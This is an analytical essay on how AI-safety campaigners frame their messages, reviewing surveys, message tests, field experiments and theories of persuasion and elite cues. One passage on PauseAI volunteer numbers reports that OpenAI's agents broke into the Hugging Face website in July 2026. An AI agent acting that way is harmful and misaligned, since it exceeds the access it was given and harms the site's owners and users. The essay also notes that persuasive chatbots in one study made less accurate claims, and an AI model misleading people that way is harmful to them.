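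Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction are a poor choice. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risks, and they wrote the paper with people from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death, and they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. People also respond better to things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a takeover by superintelligent machines.

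All three mechanisms are inferred from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI. An apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they count among the successful examples of mobilising the public. They reply that viewers in 1983 had seen images of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it suggests that a threat to everyone can mobilise people if they can picture it.

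To compare messages directly, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. The team weighted the answers so that the sample matched the country by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

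Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from giving every message a high score, as they could if they rated each one separately. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey.

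Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows. Each message's score is its number of "most" choices minus its number of "least" choices.

| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Existential risk | 8 | 50 | −42 |

The scores add up to zero, so some messages must get low scores even if all of them are persuasive. The method could produce this table if 60% of people would sign a petition after the jobs message and 58% after the existential-risk message, or if neither message would get anyone to sign.

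In the real survey, messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did very well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons scored modestly and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often the least persuasive, with existential risk scoring lowest.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, however, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That is still a low rank, but the difference matters to a movement that may recruit many of its activists from that age group.

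Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but their own results give a reason to be careful. One mental-health message, in which a speaker describes an AI therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Each theme had only three messages, so a clumsy one counts for a third of the average, and better writing might have helped the existential-risk messages too.

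More importantly for campaigners, nobody in the survey had to take a position on a policy. A respondent could find the jobs messages the most compelling and still oppose a licensing agency, a pause and strict liability. The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether any message made people more willing to act than they already were. The focus groups give some reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

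### The audiences most likely to act

The Seismic researchers also looked for people who might be easy to mobilise. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. This suggests that a campaign could gain attention by linking AI to issues people already care about, without first making AI itself a priority.

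The researchers then used answers to 15 questions to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar outlooks. Two of the groups are concerned about AI and also tend to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI a great deal and go to protests more than most, but worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older and better off, sign petitions, and worry more about society than about themselves. About 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

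Choosing audiences this way follows from the view that campaigns should activate existing support, but it doesn't show that a message would activate those audiences. People who often sign petitions might sign one about AI if asked, whatever it said about jobs or extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite internet searches as non-survey evidence. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, and through the first international summit on AI safety that November. They rose in August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on a chart, so a large rise can make a small one hard to see. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence illustrative.

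Other research supports the idea that a single identifiable victim makes people more concerned. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The experiment measured concern about AI, which is again neither a policy position nor an action.

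Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, a letter from an imagined future person, or a letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both letters made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but neither detectably changed their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. A campaign about children and AI could easily raise parents' concern without changing their policy views or actions.

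### Social Change Lab's trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults that measured action as well as appeal. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Participants read about a harm from AI, said how willing they were to act on it, and had the chance to sign a real petition for AI regulation.

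Social Change Lab summarised willingness to act in an index that gave the most effective theme, harm to the environment, a score of 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

These scores are scaled to the best theme, so they only compare the themes with one another. They don't show that environmental messages work or that extinction messages don't. If the scores are proportional to each message's effect, they fit both of the hypothetical cases below equally well.

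| Harm | Index | Rise in willingness if the environment message adds 10 points | Rise if it adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Jobs | 58 | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Relationships | 38 | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Extinction | 14 | 1.4 points | 0.1 points |

In the first case, switching a campaign's theme from extinction to the environment would be an excellent decision. In the second, the switch would gain less than one person per 100, so the choice of theme would hardly matter.

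More than a quarter of the participants signed the petition. Signing is real behaviour, which makes it better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall rate doesn't measure the effect of the messages, because some people would have signed without reading them.

Differences between themes in how many people signed the petition would also be hard to detect. In its funding proposal, Social Change Lab planned eight conditions. If the final trial had eight equal groups, each would have had about 430 people, and chance alone could have produced a gap of about 6 percentage points between two of them. The index of willingness to act may be more precise than the petition results, because a scale can detect smaller differences than a yes-or-no signature, but it depends on people's predictions of their own behavior.

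Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when harms felt close in time or when they were concerned for others. Two years of warnings about extinction may have produced more fear and helplessness than anger, because it isn't obvious whom to be angry with. By contrast, people can blame a data centre's owner for higher electricity bills, and a local council can refuse the data centre planning permission.

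Still, the trial randomized which harms people were shown, but not whether they became angry. Those who did may already have been more political or more hostile to technology companies, and either trait could explain why they acted. The result also matched what Social Change Lab expected. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), its researchers had listed grievances first among the ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one. The finding may be right, but a test in which some messages deliberately name a culprit would be more convincing.

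The ranking also depends on how researchers measure a theme's success. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, while the environment ranked first for willingness to act. People may find autonomous weapons more frightening but see more they can do about a local data centre. A campaigner who chose a message from the concern figures alone would have picked the wrong theme for mobilisation.

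Extinction did badly in both the Seismic and Social Change Lab studies, and the finding is somewhat more credible because they used different methods in different countries. The studies provide weaker evidence about the best alternative. The environment was not one of Seismic's six themes, so it could not have come first in that study. News can also change the results. Child safety featured more in participants' comments to Social Change Lab during the week when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, drew the most criticism for producing sexualised images of real people.

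### What extinction messages might still do

A message can have little effect on the average person and still build a movement. Suppose an extinction warning reaches a million people and persuades 1,000 of them to volunteer, while the rest ignore it. Suppose also that a jobs message makes 50,000 people slightly more willing to sign a petition but produces no volunteers. The jobs message would probably appear more effective in a survey of a few thousand people, because the extinction warning would produce only a handful of volunteers in a sample that size. But the extinction warning might be more useful to an organisation that needs people to run local groups.

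Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a pause because of extinction risk, offer some evidence of this. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, they doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026. They reached 681 in the week in September when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned that month, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Volunteering requires more commitment than signing an online petition.

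The episode doesn't prove that the extinction theme caused the rise. PauseAI supplied the numbers, and it held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week. The hacking incident had also made the danger look less hypothetical. Coxon's position probably mattered too. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI aligned with human intentions, publicly supported the warning and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026). An advertisement from a campaign group would not have had that authority, and Seismic's survey presented its messages without such dramatic events around them.

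Extinction messages may also suit legislators better than the public. ControlAI, which lobbies for safeguards on advanced AI, says that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its calls, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. Legislators can spend an hour with an expert, and part of their job is to consider unlikely disasters, so an argument that fails as one sentence on a screen may persuade them in a meeting. But endorsing a general call for safeguards commits a legislator to little, so the number of supporters is weaker evidence of support than their votes on a bill would be.

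There is little direct evidence that such messages change ordinary people's policy views. *Effective AI Outreach*, which favours building a mass movement, reports its own pilot study, in which short explanations of AI risk raised concern and support for regulation among 100 participants. The sample was too small to measure the effect precisely, and "regulation" is not a specific policy.

Some campaigners think they don't have to choose between warning about AI's current harms and warning about possible disasters. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. In Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, its co-founder Frieda Lurken says that people can discuss both concerns without treating them as rivals. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi,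 reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which partly supports her view.

Lurken's answer works better for a coalition, whose member groups can bring different people to the same march, than for a leaflet or short advertisement, which has room for one main point. The march was much bigger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which attracted a few dozen people, but it was still very small by London standards.

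Another possible compromise is to make people angry about how companies are developing AI. Charlieh943, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, studied protests against genetically modified crops and suggested that AI campaigners stress the injustice of companies trying to build human-level AI without democratic consent. This would give people someone to blame, which the extinction argument doesn't. It also fits Social Change Lab's finding about anger better than a plain warning does, but neither that trial nor Seismic's survey tested this message separately.

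### From near-term harms to rules for frontier AI

Many of the people who want to talk about jobs and children are mainly worried about catastrophe. They hope that public anger over current harms will lead to rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Trippenbach and colleagues use the teenage suicides as an example. To prevent more of them, a government might require companies to test chatbots before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. It could later use the same powers and inspectors to deal with catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became a single political issue, the environment.

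A test for one harm may be useless for another, though. Inspectors who check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm need psychologists and sample conversations. Checking whether a model can escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon requires other experts and much more access to the developer's systems. A law on "testing before release" could cover only consumer products and leave a company free to train any model internally.

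Recent events show that public anger can easily lead to narrower measures. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that, after the Grok scandal, the British government said it would extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots and make platforms remove abusive content within 48 hours. In the United States, the governor of Illinois responded to opposition to data centres by announcing a two-year suspension of tax incentives for new ones. Campaigners can reasonably count both as successes, but neither measure would require a developer to check whether its next model is dangerous.

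California is a more encouraging case, because in 2025 it passed both a law on companion chatbots and a law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But the timing doesn't show that the chatbot law helped the frontier law pass. The legislature had already passed a stronger frontier bill in August 2024, which the governor vetoed. The lawsuit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer didn't make the news until that October, so legislators had taken up frontier AI without a public outcry over chatbots.

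Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate much of this objection. They write that a campaign may stall at age restrictions or content warnings, which could calm the public without creating any body able to regulate frontier AI. They answer that campaigners must connect each harm to a broader demand from the start. For example, campaigners would use an advertisement about a teenager's death to call for independent testing of all powerful models, not only for parental controls. The message tests didn't measure whether people moved by the death would support that testing, which is a question about policy positions.

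### Andrew Ng's objection to message testing

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will alarm people and turn them against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he strongly disagrees with them. He was reacting to a large study by a British group, almost certainly Social Change Lab, and predicted a flood of messages about warfare and the environment.

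Ng says that harm to children and job losses deserve serious attention, but he thinks that one-sided campaigns lead to bad laws. He argues that the public already overestimates how much data centres damage the environment, and that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by hiring too many people during the pandemic. He compares the situation to nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spread fear of it for years, which held back construction and led to millions of deaths from air pollution. He supports a federal override of state AI laws partly because he fears that one badly designed state law could slow development everywhere.

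Similar criticism predates the move away from extinction messages. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarised an earlier article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety campaigns, about groups that tested which stories best convinced people that AI would cause extinction and adapted their messages to people's age, gender and politics. Ng's complaint therefore applies to how campaigners choose a message, whether it is about extinction or electricity bills.

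Campaigners can reply that testing a message doesn't make it false. A group with ten accurate reasons for a law has to decide which to mention first, and it's sensible to ask people which ones they find convincing. Some groups also care about near-term harms for their own sake. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West describes AI as reshaping society and giving technology companies new kinds of power. People who start from that concern aren't disguising a fear of extinction when they talk about work and everyday life.

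The reply is less convincing for groups whose main concern is catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend starting with harms people relate to, in order to secure rules that also cover catastrophic risks. Someone who signs a petition about chatbots and children might feel misled if they learned that its organisers were mostly trying to slow the development of superintelligence. A group could avoid this by stating both aims in the petition, but it might then collect fewer signatures. An experiment could measure any drop by showing a random half of the audience a version that mentions extinction as well as children, and counting how many in each half sign.

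## The view that campaigns can move positions on unfamiliar policies

Most people have heard few arguments about strict liability for AI developers or about incident reporting, so a campaign for either measure may supply the first ones they hear. Some researchers expect such a campaign to change more positions than an advertisement for a presidential candidate, because it has less to compete with. Klapper's 1960 account of why persuasion fails made an exception for new issues. The evidence now includes official election results as well as surveys, although most of it concerns policies unrelated to AI.

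### Why a new argument might matter more

This view starts from Zaller and Feldman's idea that people form an answer from the considerations that come to mind. Suppose each consideration has a value from 0 (strongly against a policy) to 100 (strongly in favour), and a person's answer is the average. If someone holds two considerations about licensing AI developers, each worth 50, and then hears an argument worth 90, their answer rises to (50 + 50 + 90) / 3, or about 63. If they already held twenty considerations worth 50 each, the same argument would raise their answer only to about 52.

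If a person holds *n* considerations that average *x*, a new argument worth *a* moves them by (*a* − *x*) / (*n* + 1) points. The table applies this formula to people in the middle and to opponents.

| Considerations already held | Answer before | Answer after an argument worth 90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each worth 50 | 50 | 63 | +13 |
| Twenty, each worth 50 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Two, each worth 20 | 20 | 43 | +23 |
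| Twenty, each worth 20 | 20 | 23 | +3 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can count the considerations in someone's head, and some surely matter more than others. But the calculation predicts that people will move further on policies they know less about, and that opponents will move further than people in the middle, because the argument is further from what opponents already think.

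The same arithmetic applies to opposing arguments. An argument worth 10, perhaps from a company that opposes licensing, would lower the first person in the table from 50 to about 37. As with Klapper's exception, a voter who sees an AI licensing agency as one more federal agency may bring twenty old considerations to it.

### Persuasion in parallel

Many political psychologists have predicted backlash, in which people who encounter an argument against their position end up holding that position more firmly.

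In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) used randomised experiments to argue that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they receive the same information. A 2021 draft lists 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage, immigration, free trade and drone strikes. Some were his own, and others repeated or reanalysed other people's experiments. An opinion article or a short video typically moved answers by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. He found no backlash in any of the experiments.

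In one experiment, people read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. A control group read nothing, and both groups then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited from an online work platform, the article raised Republicans' ratings by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised Republicans' ratings by 0.52 points and Democrats' by 0.29.

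Calling these shifts "parallel" overstates their similarity. Republicans on the work platform moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference that chance would seldom produce, and the rise of 0.29 among Democratic professionals could easily be due to chance. Republicans almost certainly favored a flat tax more to begin with, in which case the article widened the gap between the parties. But nothing in the results looks like backlash, and Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found none in three large survey experiments designed to give it a good chance of appearing.

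Coppock suggests that people mistake anger at a message for resistance to it. In a 2019 draft, he imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. In his invented numbers, the progressive's liking for the uncle drops from 90 to 8 out of 100, but support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, so the uncle is slightly persuasive despite the anger he causes. Support for the wall itself falls from 2 to 1. Coppock attributes this fall to a group cue, because the progressive now links the wall more closely with people they dislike. His claim covers only facts and arguments, not group cues.

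If views on AI followed the parallel pattern, a campaign would raise support overall but leave party differences in place. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's backed a pause. If a message added 5 points to each, the figures would be 63% and 49%, and the gap would still be 14 points. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a debate about the book among five political scientists, Diana Mutz asked how parallel movement could ever lead to consensus. Campaigners for a pause may not need consensus, since a law needs only a majority, not agreement between the parties.

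Coppock's results are strong evidence against the claim that people only harden in their existing views. They are less direct evidence that campaigns can move positions on unfamiliar policies, because people changed their views on gun control and immigration, which most Americans have heard a great deal about. Showing that unfamiliarity helps would require finding larger effects on obscure policies.

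### Ballot guides in Oregon

The best evidence from real votes comes from a mailing in Oregon during the 2008 general election. Rogers and Middleton (2012) studied it in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, working with Defend Oregon, a political action committee (an organisation that raises and spends money on elections). Defend Oregon wanted voters to pass four of the twelve measures on the state's ballot and reject the other eight, and it posted guides with its recommendations to most households in the state.

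Rogers and Middleton picked 700 precincts, the smallest areas for which Oregon publishes results, with a total of 320,921 registered voters. They randomly assigned 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive nothing. Nobody had to read the guide. The researchers measured the outcome using the official vote count, so they did not have to rely on what people told an interviewer.

They estimated the change in each measure's margin, which is the "yes" votes minus the "no" votes as a share of all ballots. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the share of voters persuaded is about half the change. The table shows seven of the twelve measures, using estimates that adjust for how Democratic each precinct was.

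| Measure | Guide's advice | Shift in margin towards the advice, in points | Switches per 100 voters | Statewide margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules for school boards | Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | +41.0 |
| Majority needed in property-tax elections | Yes | 3.3 | 1.7 | +12.3 |
| Limit on teaching in languages other than English | No | 4.9 | 2.5 | −12.2 |
| Mandatory minimum prison sentences | No | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.1 |
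| Exemptions from building permits | No | 2.5 | 1.3 | −8.0 |
| Penalties for political use of public resources | No | 5.1 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| New procedure for nominating candidates | No | 4.5 | 2.3 | −28.5 |

The guides shifted the result in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures, although the evidence of an effect on the building-permit measure was weak. The two exceptions, which included the school-board measure, had almost no campaign against them. Only about a fifth of the targeted households received a guide that mentioned either one, and roughly three-quarters of voters supported them, which left little room to add support.

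The guides seem to have changed how people voted rather than whether they voted, because turnout barely moved and people were about as likely as before to leave a measure blank. The guides were about as effective at winning "yes" votes as "no" votes. That would encourage anyone promoting an AI testing law, because some earlier researchers concluded that money spent on passing a ballot measure was mostly wasted.

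Two measures failed by less than the estimated effect of the guides, so Rogers and Middleton conclude that both would have passed without them. This is plausible but not certain, since the experiment left out Oregon's large precincts and the conclusion holds only if the guides also worked there. Effects did not vary with precinct size within the experiment, which supports that assumption. For the measure on prison sentences, though, the 95% range for the effect starts at about 2.3 points, only just above the margin of defeat.

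About two voters in 100 switched on each of the ten measures. That effect is much smaller than those in most survey experiments but much larger than the average of 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for contact late in a general election. The Oregon guides also arrived during a general election, with an expensive Senate race underway, which suggests that the absence of party labels on the ballot matters more than the timing.

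The results fit the theory about familiarity less well. Few voters probably had firm views on building permits for home improvements, yet the guides had the smallest effect on that measure of the ten. They moved the result on prison sentences, a familiar issue in American politics, twice as far. Chance could explain these differences, so they don't refute the theory, but the results don't show larger effects on obscure measures.

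It is also unclear why the guide worked. It told people how to vote on twelve measures, and they may have been persuaded by its arguments or simply followed the instructions of a source that seemed well informed. The version for progressive households named well-known progressive partners, which is close to a group cue. Oregon votes entirely by post, so people could fill in the ballot with the guide beside them. An AI campaign that hopes to shape opinion months before a legislature votes can't count on people having its material at hand.

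Rogers and Middleton estimate a cost of $1.84 per vote added to the margin on each measure. The figure is low partly because they divide the price of one mailing among twelve measures. A mailing about a single AI bill, at the same price and with the same average effect, would cost about $22 per vote added to the margin.

### Short messages and conversations

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) chose four policies because few people discuss them. They gave each of 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of the four: research on altering the climate, imports of prescription drugs, pay for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. Some readers saw a label saying that AI wrote the message, others saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. The labels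 made no detectable difference to how persuasive the messages were.

Average support rose by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The liability of social media platforms is a fair stand-in for the liability of AI developers, so the result is encouraging for campaigners. But every participant read a persuasive message, so there was no control group, and some of the rise might have occurred anyway. That matters little for the study's own question about labels, but a lot for whether campaigns can change views. The average also doesn't show how many people changed sides.

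*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a control group. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, including taxation, immigration and healthcare. Most participants discussed an issue with a chatbot, but some only read a 200-word persuasive message, which is much closer to a leaflet.

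Conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points, or 41%, further than its static message did, so the static message alone moved them by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison for a later model, GPT-4.5, gives almost the same figure. These were mostly ordinary issues in British politics, yet the effect is surprisingly close to the 9.74 points for little-known American policies. Because the studies differed in country, messages and design, the gap can't be attributed to unfamiliarity.

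Experiments with chatbots in three elections are a better sign that fixed opinions matter. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while similar chatbots moved Canadians and Poles by about 10 points in their own elections. American voters may have had more reasons for their views of Harris and Trump to weigh against what the chatbot told them, or they may just have been more attached to a party.

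The British experiments match the prediction about opponents. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. The experiments also provide some support for the idea that people add up considerations. Conversations moved people by 10.6 points when the persuader was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values moved people less than facts did.

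However, more claims also make messages longer, and Mutz recalls older studies in which longer messages persuaded more people even when they added nothing new. The claims also did not have to be true to persuade people. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI safety group that copied the method would have to check that its chatbot's claims were accurate, or it would deserve much of Ng's criticism.

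### Changing an opinion and signing a petition

Campaigners usually want people to act on their new opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic.

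The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also raised support for the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second study. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

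The two correlations are very imprecise because they are based on only 15 and eight cases. By a standard calculation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second could be almost anything except strongly negative. The stronger evidence is that different things drove the effects on opinions and on signatures. In the first study, versions that people said taught them more changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not produce more signatures. In the second study, giving information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

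The researchers also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. This view and the view that campaigns mobilise supporters can therefore both be right about the same conversation. Judging an argument for strict liability only by the signatures it collects would be a mistake.

### Information about AI compared with experience of it

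Campaigns would have little chance of changing people's views on AI if people formed those views mainly by using it. The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv compared the effects of using AI and of being given information about it. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), they had either a human manager or an algorithm assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers, and surveyed them weeks later about governments' use of AI in areas such as policing, welfare and education.

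Working for an algorithm affected workers' job satisfaction and performance but not their opinions about policy, whether or not they had liked working for it. Expert commentary did change opinions, and the change remained days later. Sceptics became more favourable after reading that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent. Reading about risks such as racial bias lowered support.

This is one of the few experiments on AI policy itself, and it shows people's views moving in both directions depending on what they read. The comparison between experience and information is somewhat uneven, though, because the commentary dealt with AI's effects on society, while a worker learns little about whether the police should use an algorithm from being assigned tasks by one. After a bad week of algorithmic management, a worker could reasonably keep the same view of AI in welfare offices. The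 policies also differ from those of safety campaigns, since someone who supports AI in welfare decisions could hold almost any position on testing powerful models.

### Objections about attention, politeness and easy issues

One reason critics doubt that these effects would appear outside an experiment is that researchers can make people pay attention. In the experiment on immigration and the minimum wage in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants had to stay on the page with the message for at least 30 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this point, saying it is unclear whether people would hold long political discussions with an AI system outside a survey.

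Defenders can answer that attention in the chatbot experiments was partly voluntary. Participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. However, they had signed up to answer questions for money. Oregon is a better example because Defend Oregon could not control whether anyone opened the guide. If a message moves its readers by 7 points and three in ten recipients read it, the average effect is about 2 points. This is close to the switching in Oregon, although a point on an opinion scale is not equivalent to a vote.

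Participants may also work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The risk is high in the study of little-known policies, where participants rated a policy, read an argument for it and rated it again in one sitting, so the purpose was not hard to guess. Follow-up surveys can partly check for this, because people have less reason to keep up a polite answer a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. The part that remained was probably a real change of view, and the rest could have been politeness or forgetting.

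Even when a study measures real behaviour, people who know they are being watched may act to be agreeable. The petition signers gave their names during a paid study, after a chatbot had urged them to sign for several minutes, so some may have signed for that reason. Oregon's voters cast secret ballots and didn't know they were in an experiment. This objection therefore weakens the evidence from the large survey effects much more than the evidence from the smaller field effects.

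Researchers also tend to pick issues on which people's views can change. Gallegos and colleagues say they avoided polarised policies because persuasion would have been limited. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first set of ten issues to have moderate initial support, which left room for change. The average effects are therefore larger than a campaign could achieve on a typical political issue.

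The choice is less of a problem for AI, at least for now, because several AI measures resemble the ones the researchers chose. Few people know about strict liability, and about half the public supports a pause, so there are many people on both sides to persuade. But the experiments would greatly overstate what a campaign for testing before release could gain, because support is already so high that few people are left to win over.

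Experiments in natural settings usually show smaller effects than surveys do. In *Conversation Among Critics*, John Sides argues that researchers can produce survey results far faster than anyone can test them in the field. He adds that Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on many issues have moved apart over the years, which is hard to reconcile with parallel persuasion. Andrew Little replies that the two sides may respond to information in the same way but receive different information. If one voter hears mostly about chatbots that harm teenagers and another mostly about losing a race with China, their views on a pause could diverge without any backlash.

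The critics also worry that campaign messages rarely consist of arguments alone. Eunji Kim notes that most persuasive messages now carry signals about which groups support what. Sides asked for a real case in which information had mattered as much as those signals, and Little suggested gay marriage. Sides agreed that gay rights and the legalisation of marijuana were the best examples, but added that group cues were now lowering Republican support for gay rights. Jamie Druckman replied more modestly that the content of a message can still matter when people know where their party stands.

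AI policy has fewer such signals than most issues, and Margalit sees this as an opportunity, though "perhaps only a temporary one", to build a coalition across party lines.

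## The view that policy opinions follow parties and leaders

The opportunity Margalit describes would end if party leaders took clearly opposite sides on AI. Few voters have time to study licensing or strict liability, so many may adopt the position of a politician they trust, which political scientists call following an elite cue. On this view, a campaign that wins over one party's leaders can lose the other party's voters.

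### Zaller's model

The best-known version of this view comes from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller kept the idea from his work with Feldman that people answer survey questions using whatever comes to mind, and added an account of how those ideas reach them. A message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it and also accepts it:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

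People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are better at resisting them. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A Republican who ignores politics might like an argument for AI licensing without realising that it comes from Democrats. One who watches the news every evening will know where the argument comes from and will probably reject it.

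The table uses invented numbers for voters who might hear a message from the other party.

| Political attention | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

People in the middle move most, because inattentive people rarely hear the message and attentive people usually reject it.

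If leaders of both parties support a measure, attentive voters no longer have a partisan reason to resist it. Suppose everyone who receives the message has a 0.8 chance of accepting it. The chance that a voter's opinion changes is then 0.16 at low attention, 0.40 at medium attention and 0.72 at high attention. These chances are the same for both parties' voters, so their opinions converge.

When leaders disagree, voters hear two opposing messages. Zaller (1991) had already modelled this case in *Information, Values, and Opinion*. Suppose people accept their own party's message at a rate of 0.8 and the other party's at the rates in the first table.

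| Political attention | Chance of change from own party's message | Chance of change from other party's message |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The two messages are equally effective among people who follow the news least, but among those who follow it most, their own party's message is eight times as effective as the other party's. As a result, supporters of the two parties diverge mainly if they follow the news.

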